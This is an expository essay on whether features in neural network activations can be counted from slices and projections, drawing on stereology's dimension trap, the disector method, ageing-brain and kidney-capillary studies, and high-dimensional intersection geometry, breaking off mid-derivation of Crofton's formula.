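# Can Features in a Neural Network Be Counted from Slices and Projections? A Lesson from Stereology

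## Background: features, activations and lower-dimensional views

Microscopists and neural network researchers both infer how many objects a structure contains from views with fewer dimensions than the structure itself. A pathologist may compare a thin section of diseased tissue with one of healthy tissue, find more spots of a certain cell type on the diseased section, and conclude that the disease makes those cells multiply. A researcher may fit a learned dictionary to the internal states of each of two language models, find more entries about chemistry in one dictionary, and conclude that its model has more chemistry concepts.

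Stereology estimates properties of three-dimensional structures, such as volume, surface area and number, from measurements on flat sections. *Stereological determination of particle size distributions for similar convex bodies* (2023) defines it more broadly as the estimation of higher-dimensional information from lower-dimensional samples, a definition that can also cover spaces with more than three dimensions.

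A cut through a cell leaves a flat outline called a profile. Ochs and Schipke (2021), in *A short primer on lung stereology*, explain that the number of profiles depends on the cells' height as well as their number, because a plane is more likely to hit a large cell than a small one. A pathologist may therefore see more spots because the cells have grown larger, even if their number has not changed. Stereologists call the mistake of inferring particle numbers from single sections the "dimension trap".

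Neural networks are easily compared to biological tissue. On the landing page of Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of learned dictionaries for language models, the developers liken these tools to the microscopes biologists use to study individual cells. But no published work seems to apply stereology to a network's internal activations. The closest work concerns a network's inputs. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) count the points along a line at which neurons switch on or off, and cite Crofton's formula, a classical link between such counts and the area of the switching boundaries. Applying stereology to activations therefore relies on an analogy with tissue, which needs an argument wherever the two might differ.

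### Activation vectors and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, a layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. A list of 2,000 numbers is a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions, with one axis for each number. In loose usage, any of these axes is called a neuron, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reserves the word for axes that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each number separately. Other axes are arbitrary, because one could rotate them and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes.

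A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". That is vaguer than one would like in something one hopes to count, and Elhage and colleagues, who considered three working definitions, did not commit themselves firmly to any of them. On the most common account of how networks represent features, each one corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction wᵢ and takes the value fᵢ on some input, the activation vector is the weighted sum

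h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The values fᵢ may depend on the text in very complicated ways. Only the step from the values to the vector is a plain sum.

Some features may not fit on a line. The days of the week, for example, could lie around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A feature whose values lie along a curve or surface is called a feature manifold. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes such higher-dimensional features as quite plausible. The interpretability company Goodfire found that most concepts in the vision models it examined were multidimensional.

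### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

The smallest instructive case is three features in a plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other, so the inner product of any two is −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with value t, the inner products of the activation vector with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then removes the two false readings and leaves the exact answer. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value t, the same procedure gives t/2, t/2 and 0, which identifies the right features at half their strength. If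 all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

The scheme works to the extent that features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it kept more of them and let their directions overlap. They warned that it is "very unclear" what carries over from such toy models to real networks.

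The evidence from larger models is less direct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points to the many polysemantic neurons that researchers have found, which respond to several unrelated properties. Superposition would produce such neurons, but they could also appear simply because the features don't line up with the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie exactly on the axes of two neurons and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, although the features are still at right angles and there are still only as many features as dimensions.

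The number of recoverable features also depends on the method of reading them. In another example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A ReLU decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 percent when p = 0.01. The best linear decoder explains 50 percent however rare the features become. At p = 0.01 and a tolerance of, say, 5 percent unexplained variance, the ReLU decoder recovers both features and the linear decoder recovers neither. The feature count therefore depends on the choice of decoder and tolerance even when the whole activation space is observed, rather than a slice or projection.

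### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained language model nobody knows the feature directions beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler model that researchers train to estimate them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the version that Google trained on its Gemma 3 language models. The encoder takes an activation vector h, multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset to each entry, and sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The result is a sparse code z, a long list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero:

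z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here σ stands for the thresholding step. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the code:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is one direction in activation space, and the code gives the amount of each direction to add. Training adjusts the matrices, offsets and thresholds to reduce the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in the code. The constant λ sets how much extra error is worth accepting in order to use one entry fewer.

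Each entry in the learned dictionary, together with its direction, is called a latent. McDougall and colleagues use this word to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features that the language model may contain. Many writers do not make this distinction, and according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" now most often refers to the dictionary elements themselves. Under that usage, a count of latents is a count of features by definition, so the question of whether it corresponds to anything in the network does not arise.

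Researchers choose the total number of latents, the dictionary width, before training starts. For four selected layers in each of five Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with widths of roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million on the same kind of activations. The widest dictionary therefore has about sixty times as many latents as the narrowest for the same language model. They also set targets for the average number of active latents per token, such as 10, 50 or 150. Because researchers choose both numbers, neither measures the network. To learn something from a count, a researcher has to count something narrower, such as the latents that respond to chemistry at a fixed width.

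Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that the loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, so whether the SAE recovers the network's own structure must be tested separately. An SAE can spread one concept over several latents and still have a low loss. Shi and colleagues cite a result from Korznikov and colleagues, who constrained the directions of some SAEs to stay close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the latents correspond one-to-one to features.

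### Sections, projections and coordinate samples

Discussions of high-dimensional data use "slice", "projection" and "sample" loosely, but these operations lose different information. A slice, or section, keeps only the part of an object that lies in a chosen plane, as a microscope slide does. A projection maps every point onto a lower-dimensional space, as an X-ray image does, so points that were far apart can land on the same spot. A coordinate sample contains the activations of only some neurons.

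The three directions at 120 degrees show how much the choice matters. Suppose the plane's axes are two neurons, feature 1 points along the positive axis of neuron 1, and every input activates exactly one feature. The activation vectors then form three spokes around the origin.

A section along the axis of neuron 1 keeps only vectors for which neuron 2 is zero. The whole spoke of feature 1 remains, but the other two disappear, so an observer would count one feature instead of three. A projection onto the same axis keeps every vector, but features 2 and 3 at value t both land at −t/2, so the observer would count two. Projecting onto the axis of neuron 2 separates features 2 and 3, at about 0.87t and −0.87t, but the whole spoke of feature 1 falls on the origin, where it looks like no activity. The observer would again count two, this time because feature 1 is missed rather than because features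 2 and 3 overlap.

Recording neuron 1 alone gives the same numbers as projecting onto its axis. In general, recording a subset of neurons is the same as projecting onto the space that their axes span. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022), for example, defines the function that a single neuron computes using a projection to one coordinate. Picking the neurons at random raises the statistical question of whether they are typical of the rest, but recording them is still a projection, so a theorem about plane sections does not apply without further argument.

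Part of the confusion comes from the word "slice". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article on image-recognition networks, arranges the activations of one layer in a cube, with two axes for position in the image and one for the type of detector, and refers to "slices" of that cube. Such a slice is a selection of entries from a table of numbers, or in stereological terms a coordinate sample, rather than a cut through activation space.

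### Four senses of size

For a cell on a slide, the relevant size is its height perpendicular to the cut. A feature has no single equivalent measure, and calling a feature "large" can mean at least four things.

Strength is the size of the feature's activation. A feature for French might have a high value in the middle of a French paragraph and a low one at a borrowed word in an English sentence. Strengths from different layers are not directly comparable. McDougall and colleagues found that the raw lengths of activation vectors can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers or sites, so they rescaled the vectors before training.

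Frequency is the share of inputs on which the feature is active. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, lists a latent for the word "counted" with an activation density of 0.009 percent, or about one token in 11,000. A feature can be this rare and still be strong whenever it appears. However, this density was measured for a latent, not a feature, and training can influence it. For example, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that are active very often.

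Extent is the range of values that a feature covers. A feature that is only present or absent has very little extent, while the circle of weekdays has more. Goodfire observes that no single latent in a dictionary captures a whole curved manifold, though a group of latents can. A single feature of large extent may therefore take up many latents, which is called tiling.

Spread is the number of neurons or layers over which the network distributes a feature. In the 45-degree example, the rotation increases each feature's spread from one neuron to two without changing its strength, frequency or extent. McDougall and colleagues note that when features are spread across layers, separate SAEs for each layer give an incomplete picture. One response is the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained jointly on several layers, or on two models, with a separate output direction for each layer or model.

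## Why a count on a plane section mixes number with size

Suppose a block of tissue is 1 millimetre thick and a technician cuts it horizontally at a random level. A cell 10 micrometres tall takes up one hundredth of the thickness, so the cut has a 1 in 100 chance of passing through it. For a cell 15 micrometres tall, the chance is 1.5 in 100.

### The profile-count formula

To extend this to a whole population, let the block have top area A and thickness T, and let it hold N_V cells per unit volume. It then contains N_V × A × T cells. A random horizontal cut hits a cell of height H with probability H/T, so the expected number of profiles is N_V × A × T × H̄/T, where H̄ is the mean height of the cells. The thickness cancels. Dividing by the area gives the expected number of profiles per unit area:

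Q_A = N_V × H̄

In *Stereology*, Baddeley calls this the DeHoff–Rhines equation. It holds for cells of any size, however unevenly they are spread through the block, as long as the level of the cut is random. It assumes that a cut leaves at most one profile per cell, which can fail for a cell with branches. The argument also works in more than three dimensions, with the volume of a lower-dimensional projection in place of the height.

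If a tissue contains 100,000 round cells per cubic millimetre, each 10 micrometres (0.01 millimetres) across, a section shows 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 profiles per square millimetre. If the cells grow to 15 micrometres and their density stays the same, the count rises by half to 1,500, although no cells have been added. A count of 1,500 could also come from 150,000 cells of the original size, or from 75,000 cells 20 micrometres across. The count can even rise when the number of cells falls: if a fifth of the original cells die and the rest grow to 15 micrometres, it goes from 1,000 to 1,200.

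The example is slightly oversimplified, because growing cells need room. At this density, cells of 10 micrometres fill about 5 percent of the tissue and cells of 15 micrometres about 18 percent. If the tissue swells to make room, the same cells are spread over 12 percent more volume, their density falls to about 89,000 per cubic millimetre, and the section contains roughly 1,330 profiles. Ochs and Schipke use the term "reference trap" for the general problem that a ratio such as cells per cubic millimetre can change because of its numerator, its denominator, or both.

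When a tissue contains cells of different sizes, a section also distorts their proportions. Suppose half of the 100,000 cells are 5 micrometres across and half are 15. The small cells contribute 250 profiles per square millimetre and the large ones 750, so the large cells make up half the population but three quarters of the profiles.

Larger cells usually leave larger profiles, so if cells were perfect spheres, we could in principle estimate their size from the section and divide it out of the count. Baddeley describes Wicksell's result that the distribution of circle sizes on a section determines both the number of spheres and the distribution of their sizes. But cells are not perfect spheres, and the calculation is numerically unstable, so small irregularities in the data can cause large errors.

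Without an assumption about shape, a plane section may not contain the information needed to separate number from size. If a fixed number of upright, flat-ended columnar cells, each 10 micrometres wide, grow from 10 to 15 micrometres tall, a horizontal section will show 50 percent more profiles, each as wide as before. The section would look the same if the cells had stayed 10 micrometres tall and their number had increased by 50 percent.

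### How each measure changes dimension

Baddeley points out that a number per unit volume has the unit 1/length³, while a count per unit area has the unit 1/length². The two differ by a length, which in the formula is the height. Volume, surface area and length avoid this problem because each leaves a trace on the section that corresponds to it alone. DeHoff (2000) sets out most of these relations in *Probes, populations, samples, measurements and relations in stereology*. They hold on average over sections with random positions and, for surface area and length, random orientations.

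| Property of the tissue | Its trace on a section | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (3 dimensions) | Area | Volume fraction = area fraction |
| Surface area (2 dimensions) | Length of a boundary line | Surface per volume = 4/π × line length per area |
| Length (1 dimension) | Points | Length per volume = 2 × points per area |
| Number (0 dimensions) | None | Profiles per area = number per volume × mean height |

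We can therefore estimate proportions by volume from a flat section. In Baddeley's example, a section of a gazelle's lung was photographed under a grid of 40 test points. Seven points fell on tissue and the rest on air, so tissue makes up an estimated 7/40, or 17.5 percent, of the lung's volume. This method doesn't require knowing the shape of the air spaces. The French mineralogist Delesse published the underlying principle in 1847, for measuring the mineral content of rocks.

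Even a count of particle profiles estimates a well-defined property, though a less useful one. In DeHoff's list, the count gives the total curvature of the particles' surfaces per unit volume, divided by 2π. A sphere of radius r has a total curvature of 4πr, and dividing by 2π gives 2r, its diameter. For spheres, this result is therefore the same as the profile-count formula.

The factor of 2 for length follows from the same formula. Cut a long, thin, winding object into short straight pieces of length ℓ. A piece at an angle θ to the perpendicular of the section has a height of ℓ × |cos θ|, and over all directions in space the average of |cos θ| is exactly 1/2. The mean height is therefore ℓ/2, and the formula becomes

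Q_A = N_V × ℓ/2 = L_V/2

where L_V is the total length per unit volume. The number of pieces and their length enter only as a product. Capillaries, the finest blood vessels, are thin enough to treat in this way. A tissue with 1,000 capillaries of 50 micrometres and one with 500 capillaries of 100 micrometres have the same total length, and so, on average, the same number of capillary profiles. A researcher who reports the "number of capillaries per square millimetre" has measured half the capillary length per unit volume, and the figure contains no separate information on how many capillaries there are.

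The table can also mislead when people use it to infer a solid from its trace. A line on a section may be a sheet cut across or a thread that happens to lie in the plane. Sections of quenched steel, for example, contain thin streaks of a hard constituent called martensite. Streaks on section after section point to plates, because a random plane cuts plates along lines but cuts most needles crosswise, leaving small spots. Stereologists often tell a story in which metallurgists mistook the streaks for needles.

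Greninger and Troiano wrote in *Crystallography of Austenite Decomposition* (1940) that metallurgists had "long believed" that martensite forms as plates. They still wrote of martensite "needles" in *Mechanism of Martensite Formation* (1941), but they put the word in quotation marks. Metallurgists had apparently kept using the word after they stopped believing that martensite forms as needles.

Misreadings also occur in the other direction. Richard Fonda, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a coarse form of martensite in low-carbon steels that looked like plates even to researchers who had examined two perpendicular faces of the sample. Three-dimensional analysis showed that the pieces were laths, which are long and narrow. The same ASM International article describes branching crystals, or dendrites, that appear on a section as isolated particles. One dendrite leaves several profiles,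 so the count is too high even if the observer knows the crystals' height.

Anatomists used to describe the liver's cells as arranged in cords. By the usual account, they did so for about a century, until Elias (1949) argued in *A re-examination of the structure of the mammalian liver* that the cells form plates. A plate one cell thick, cut across, looks like a single row of cells, and so does a cord that lies in the plane of the section. As with martensite, the old name is still used. *Plate 10.216 Liver*, from an anatomical atlas by Bergman, Afifi and Heidger, labels the structures "hepatic cords" and then defines them as sheets or plates one cell thick.

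### Abercrombie's correction for thick sections

Real sections are slabs, often several micrometres thick, and a microscopist looks through the whole slab. Abercrombie (1946), in *Estimation of Nuclear Population from Microtome Sections*, worked out what the thickness does to a count of cell nuclei. Let the slab have thickness M and the nuclei a mean height of L. Imagine one round nucleus that just touches the slab from above and another that just touches it from below. Any nucleus whose centre lies between those two positions is at least partly inside the slab, so the centres of the visible nuclei cover a range of M + L. Only those with centres in the slab itself, a range of M, should count towards its volume. If A is the raw count and P the number of nuclei with their centres in the slab, then

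P = A × M / (L + M)

For nuclei 10 micrometres tall in a section 10 micrometres thick, the raw count is twice the true number. Abercrombie thought errors of this size might be common.

In a slab of thickness M, the raw count per unit area is N_V × (L + M), which becomes N_V × L for an infinitely thin section. With 100,000 cells per cubic millimetre and sections 5 micrometres thick, cell growth from 10 to 15 micrometres raises the count from 1,500 to 2,000 per square millimetre. This false increase is a third, compared with a half for an infinitely thin section, and it is smaller still in thicker sections. But a view through a thick slab is partly a projection, as Baddeley notes, and some objects may hide others.

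Abercrombie found published examples where the distinction might matter. In a 1937 study of guinea pigs, Kirkman had counted two types of cell in the pituitary gland after removal of the sex glands. The basophils had increased in both number and size, and the acidophils had decreased in both. Abercrombie commented that the changes in size could possibly explain the changes in number.

The correction requires a value for L, and Abercrombie suggested measuring the nuclei on other sections, cut at right angles to the first. Some of the nuclei on those sections are fragments too, so the measured height is too low and the corrected density too high. Abercrombie estimated that the error seldom exceeds 10 percent.

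A second method in the same paper does not require the cell height. The microscopist cuts alternate sections at two thicknesses, such as 5 and 12 micrometres, and subtracts the thinner section's count from the thicker section's. At the density used above, cells 10 micrometres tall give 1,500 and 2,200 profiles per square millimetre, and cells 15 micrometres tall give 2,000 and 2,700. The difference in both cases is 700, the number of cell centres per square millimetre in the extra 7 micrometres. Dividing 700 by 0.007 millimetres gives the true density of 100,000 cells per cubic millimetre. Abercrombie considered this method more laborious than the first and about as inaccurate in practice. Robert Williams, who annotated Abercrombie's paper in 1998, found this judgment puzzling because the subtraction was the earliest technically unbiased method of counting cells in sections that Williams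 knew of.

### The disector

The method stereologists now recommend, the disector, also uses subtraction, but it compares two sections at different levels instead of two thicknesses. It appeared in 1984 in a paper signed D. C. Sterio, an anagram of "disector". Peters (1998), in a review of research on ageing brains, attributes it to the stereologist Hans Jørgen Gundersen.

The observer takes two parallel sections a short, known distance t apart. One is the reference section and the other the look-up section. On the reference section the observer marks a frame of known area a, goes through the cell profiles inside it one by one, and looks for each cell at the matching place on the look-up section. If the cell is there too, the observer ignores it. If it has disappeared, the observer adds one to the tally, which is written Q⁻. After repeating this at many random positions, the observer divides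 the total tally by the total volume examined:

N_V = ΣQ⁻ / Σ(a × t)

Suppose every cell has the same height H, greater than the distance t between the two sections. The reference section cuts N_V × H cells per unit area. Of these, N_V × (H − t) also reach the look-up section, because a cell must span the gap to appear in both. The remaining N_V × t cells appear only in the reference section, and their number does not depend on H. With sections 3 micrometres apart, cells 10 micrometres tall give 1,000 profiles per square millimetre, of which 700 continue into the look-up section and 300 do not. Cells 15 micrometres tall give 1,500 profiles, of which 1,200 continue and 300 do not. In both cases, dividing 300 by 0.003 millimetres gives 100,000 cells per cubic millimetre. In a mixed population, height cancels separately for each size of cell.

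The observer counts the cell tops that lie between the two planes, and every cell has one top, however tall it is. Counting a network's features by the first layer in which they appear would work similarly.

Profiles that cross the edge of the frame need a separate counting rule, because a large profile is more likely to cross an edge than a small one, just as a large particle is more likely to meet the section plane. Gundersen's rule treats two sides of the frame, and their extensions, as forbidden lines. The observer counts every profile that lies at least partly in the frame, unless it touches a forbidden line. If copies of the frame tiled the plane, each profile would be counted in exactly one of them.

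Baddeley gives an example of estimating the density of nuclei in a glomerulus, one of the tiny balls of capillaries that filter blood in the kidney. The two planes were 4 micrometres apart and the frame covered 527 square micrometres. Three nuclei met the counting rule, so the estimate was 3/(4 × 527) = 0.00142 per cubic micrometre, or about 1.4 million per cubic millimetre. A single frame is far too little for a reliable estimate, and Ochs and Schipke recommend counting 100 to 200 events per organ, spread widely over it.

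The disector assumes nothing about the shape of the cells, but according to Baddeley it does assume that no cell is small enough to fit between the planes without touching either, and that the observer can tell when profiles on the two sections belong to the same cell. If the planes are 3 micrometres apart and some cells are only 2 micrometres tall, the method misses a third of those cells, so the count again depends on size. *Quantifying Golgi structure using EM*, a paper on imaging cell structures with electron microscopes, recommends spacing the planes a quarter to a third of the particles' height apart. Matching profiles is harder for cells with branches, which may leave one section and reappear in the next. Ochs and Schipke note that an observer can instead follow a well-defined landmark inside each cell, such as the nucleolus.

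The disector alone gives a density, so it is still subject to the reference trap. A common remedy is to sample a known fraction of the whole organ. If an observer counts 200 cells in 1/500 of a brain region, the region contains an estimated 100,000 cells. *Total Number Is Important*, a review of the method's use on rodent brains, points out that changes in tissue volume don't affect this estimate because volume isn't used to calculate it.

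### Do people lose neurons as they age?

A dispute about the ageing human brain shows how these errors can combine. In studies from 1955 and 1970, which Peters reviews, Brody compared people aged 18 to 95 and found that the density of neurons fell with age by about 50 percent in the superior frontal and superior temporal gyri, and by 20 to 30 percent in two other regions. Several studies in the 1970s and 1980s reported similar declines, and it became widely believed that people steadily lose neurons.

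*Are Neurons of the Human Cerebral Cortex Really Lost During Aging?* (Haug, 1985) challenged the claim that the cortex loses neurons with age. The objection, as Peters reports it, concerns shrinkage, not the height of cell profiles, although stereologists like to cite it as a case of misread sections. Haug's group had examined more than 120 brains and concluded that young brains shrink up to 15 percent more than old ones when prepared for the microscope. This packs the neurons in young brains more tightly, so old brains look depleted by comparison. After correcting for the difference, Haug found no overall change in the number of cortical neurons.

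Shrinkage alone would probably not account for Brody's largest figures. If the 15 percent refers to volume, an old brain with all its neurons would appear 15 percent less dense than a young one. If it refers to length in every direction, the apparent deficit would be 39 percent, since 0.85³ is about 0.61, and that is still less than 50 percent. Terry and colleagues, who examined 51 carefully screened brains in 1987, suggested that some of the earlier studies may also have included people with Alzheimer's disease, which destroys many neurons.

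Cell shrinkage may have added to the error. Terry and colleagues found that large neurons shrink with age, which leaves more small ones but the same overall density. *Morphometry of the human cortex cerebri and corpus striatum during aging* (1991) also reports smaller neurons but no loss of them. By the profile-count formula, a 10 percent fall in mean cell height removes 10 percent of the profiles from a thin section, even if no cell dies. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the reported losses, because most of the early studies applied some mathematical correction based on an assumed shape.

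Later studies with the disector found much smaller losses. In 1997, Pakkenberg and Gundersen estimated from 94 brains that the cortex loses about 9.5 percent of its neurons over adult life, and *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives a difference of less than 10 percent between the ages of 20 and 90. Peters doubted that even this loss was real, because healthy people can differ by a factor of two in their number of neurons and some of the older subjects may have had undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease.

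Removing the size bias did not make every result agree. Peters lists three disector studies of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. One found a loss of neurons with age from the part called CA1. Another found no loss there but a 31 percent loss from the hilus, a neighbouring part. The third found a 67 percent loss from CA1 and none from the hilus. An unbiased method is right on average but can still give poor estimates from too few samples. Popken and Farel applied the recommended disector protocol to clusters of nerve cells near the spinal cord and found sampling errors of up to 50 percent, because the cells were so unevenly spread. They had to examine many more pairs of sections. No choice of sections can settle which cells should count as neurons, and Regeur and colleagues reported that the main limitation of their counts was the difficulty of telling neurons from glial cells,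 the brain's supporting cells.

### More capillaries or longer ones

Two studies of rat kidneys had to separate number from size. Earlier work had shown that the total length of capillaries in each glomerulus increased in sick animals. The increase might have come from new capillaries or from the lengthening of old ones. Profile counts could not distinguish between these explanations, because such counts measure length.

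Counting capillaries requires a definition of one capillary, which is not obvious in a network whose vessels branch and rejoin. Nyengaard and Marcussen (1993), in *The number of glomerular capillaries*, proposed counting loops. A new capillary that connects two points of an existing network creates exactly one new loop and so changes the network's Euler number, a measure of how its parts connect, by one. An observer can estimate the Euler number with a disector, by noting where capillary profiles join, separate or disappear between neighbouring sections. Nyengaard and Marcussen also reconstructed two glomeruli completely and counted the same number of capillaries as they had obtained from the Euler number.

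Nyengaard and Rasch (1993), in *The impact of experimental diabetes mellitus in rats on glomerular capillary number*, applied this method to eight healthy rats, seven rats with diabetes for 10 days and six with diabetes for 50 days.

| Mean per group | Healthy | Diabetes, 10 days | Diabetes, 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capillaries per glomerulus | 215 | 260 | 316 |
| Mean length of a capillary (micrometres) | 58.1 | 65.6 | 61.3 |
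| Total capillary length per glomerulus (millimetres) | 12.5 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| Volume of a glomerulus (million cubic micrometres) | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.67 |

After 50 days, total capillary length had risen by 55 percent. The number of capillaries had risen by 47 percent and their mean length by only 6 percent, so nearly all of the growth came from new capillaries. Lengthening played a larger part in the first 10 days, when mean length rose by 13 percent and number by 21 percent.

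The number of profiles per unit area is half the capillary length per unit volume, so the same figures imply a count of about 5,500 capillary profiles per square millimetre of glomerulus in the healthy rats and 5,800 in the rats that had had diabetes for 50 days. The real proliferation of capillaries would have appeared as an increase of only 6 percent, because the glomeruli had also grown by 46 percent, which spread the new capillaries over a larger volume.

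Bertram and Cahill (2000), in *Glomerular capillary growth and cellular hyperplasia*, used the same counting method on a different disease and reached the opposite conclusion, that the existing capillaries had mainly lengthened. They gave rats repeated doses of puromycin aminonucleoside, a drug that eventually scars the glomeruli. After seven weeks, the treated rats had almost 4 millimetres more capillary length per glomerulus than the untreated rats, but averaged 114 capillary loops per glomerulus against 133. At 13 weeks, the averages were 139 and 142. The result somewhat surprised Bertram and Cahill, since all earlier studies with this technique had found an increase in number.

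They also warned that the high variance of their estimates might conceal a real change. At seven weeks, the standard deviation among the six untreated rats was 51 loops, more than a third of the mean. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a 95 percent interval for the difference of about 70 fewer loops in the treated rats to about 35 more. A rise of 47 percent, as in the diabetic rats, is therefore hard to reconcile with the data, but a rise of 20 percent would fit.

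## What a plane section would count in a space of thousands of dimensions

A plane has one dimension fewer than the block of tissue it cuts. In a language model with 4,096-dimensional activation vectors, a plane has 4,094 fewer dimensions than the space it cuts, so it misses most of the objects a researcher might want to count.

### What a random plane can meet

On a section of tissue, each object loses one dimension: a sheet leaves a line, a thread a point, and a point nothing. In n dimensions, each object loses n − 2. If a k-dimensional object and a plane are in general position, meaning that neither is specially aligned with the other, any intersection has dimension

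k + 2 − n

and if this number is negative, they do not meet at all. *Intersection and proximity of processes of flats* (2014) uses the general rule for flats, which are lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts: add up their dimensions and subtract n for every flat after the first.

With n = 4,096, a random plane meets only objects of at least 4,094 dimensions. A recorded activation vector is a point, so k = 0. A feature that corresponds to one direction traces out a ray, so k = 1. The circle of weekdays also has k = 1, or k = 2 if the feature's strength can vary. A random plane misses all of these. Recording a billion vectors would not help, because each one is a point.

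The result is the same for combinations of features. If a sparse autoencoder uses 150 latents for a token, its reconstruction lies in a flat of at most 150 dimensions, far short of the 4,094 a flat would need to meet a plane. The section would need 3,946 dimensions to meet a 150-dimensional flat at even one point. A plane through the origin does meet every feature's ray, but only where the feature's strength is zero.

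A thicker section would include every vector within some distance of the plane, but a section thick enough to include a typical vector would include nearly all vectors of the same length, making the view a projection. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector of length 1 has on average only 2/4,096 of its squared length in a random plane through the origin, so it typically lies about 0.9998 from the plane.

### How strongly size would affect the count

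Suppose the space contained solid balls instead of points and rays. The following derivation is original, but it only extends the three-dimensional argument about cell height.

Let the balls have radius r and let their centres lie at random, with an average of N per unit of n-dimensional volume. A ball meets the plane if its centre is within r of it. There are n − 2 directions perpendicular to the plane, so for each point of the plane, the possible centres directly above, below or beside it fill an (n − 2)-dimensional ball of radius r. The expected number of profiles per unit area is therefore

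Q_A = N × V_{n−2}(r), where V_m(r) = π^{m/2} r^m / Γ(m/2 + 1)

is the volume of an m-dimensional ball and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For n = 3, the one-dimensional "ball" is a line segment of length 2r, so the formula returns the diameter, as it should.

For larger n, the count grows as r^(n−2). In 10 dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the count by 2⁸ = 256. In 100 dimensions, increasing the radius by 10 percent multiplies it by about 11,400. In 4,096 dimensions, an increase of 0.1 percent, too small to notice in most measurements, multiplies it by about 60.

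The exponent is easier to understand if we remove one dimension at a time. Spanos and Thäle (2025), in *Wicksell's corpuscle problem in spaces of constant curvature*, study sections with one dimension fewer than the space. In flat space of any dimension, their formula gives a count equal to the density times the mean diameter. Kötzer and Molchanov, in *On the domain of attraction for the lower tail*, point out that repeating such cuts produces a section of any lower dimension. Each cut multiplies the count by a factor proportional to the radius, and going from 4,096 dimensions to a plane takes 4,094 cuts.

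If the balls differ in size, the mean of r^(n−2) replaces r^(n−2). This mean also appears in Kötzer and Molchanov's formula for profile sizes. In 10 dimensions, if half the balls have radius 1 and half have radius 2, the large balls produce 99.6 percent of the profiles.

Real activations do not meet the assumptions behind these figures. The calculation assumes solid bodies with thickness in every direction, centres spread evenly through the space, and a plane placed without regard to them. Recorded activations are points, and a cluster of them has no definite surface. They may also vary far more in some directions than in others. For bodies that are not balls, the expected count depends on the volume of their (n − 2)-dimensional shadows, and halving a shadow's width in ten directions would shrink that volume roughly a thousandfold.

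Many language models also rescale each activation vector to a standard length before passing it to the next layer, which puts the vectors near a sphere. Spanos and Thäle also solved the problem for spheres, where an integral of powers of a cosine replaces the diameter. They found that an earlier treatment had omitted an exponent, which is harmless in two dimensions but causes a substantial error in three or more.

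The formula shows that a count on a random plane, if anyone made one, would be almost entirely a measure of size. It therefore doesn't predict how wrong existing feature counts are.

### The flat pieces of a ReLU network

Researchers use sections to study how a ReLU network divides its input space into pieces. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network computes a single affine function, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive neurons form a flat-sided region, usually called a linear region or polytope.

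These regions have as many dimensions as the input space, so by the intersection rule they appear on a plane as polygons. The boundaries between them have n − 1 dimensions and appear as lines on a plane, or as points on a line. A neuron in the first layer has a flat boundary, while the boundaries of neurons in later layers bend where they cross those of neurons in earlier layers.

Many researchers treat the number of regions as a measure of how complicated a function the network computes, but the number depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature. Their example network has two inputs and six hidden neurons. Its output follows three different affine formulas, but it has seven activation patterns. Depending on the definition,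 this network has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions.

They also proved that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly does not exist. With two hidden layers, just deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. Counting regions on a line or plane is feasible for networks of moderate size, which explains much of its appeal.

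### Crossings along a line measure boundary area

Counting boundary crossings along random lines estimates a definite property of the full space. Take a small flat patch of boundary and a line at an angle θ to the perpendicular of the patch. The chance that the line hits the patch is proportional to the patch's area times |cos θ|. Averaging over all directions gives a version of Crofton's formula:

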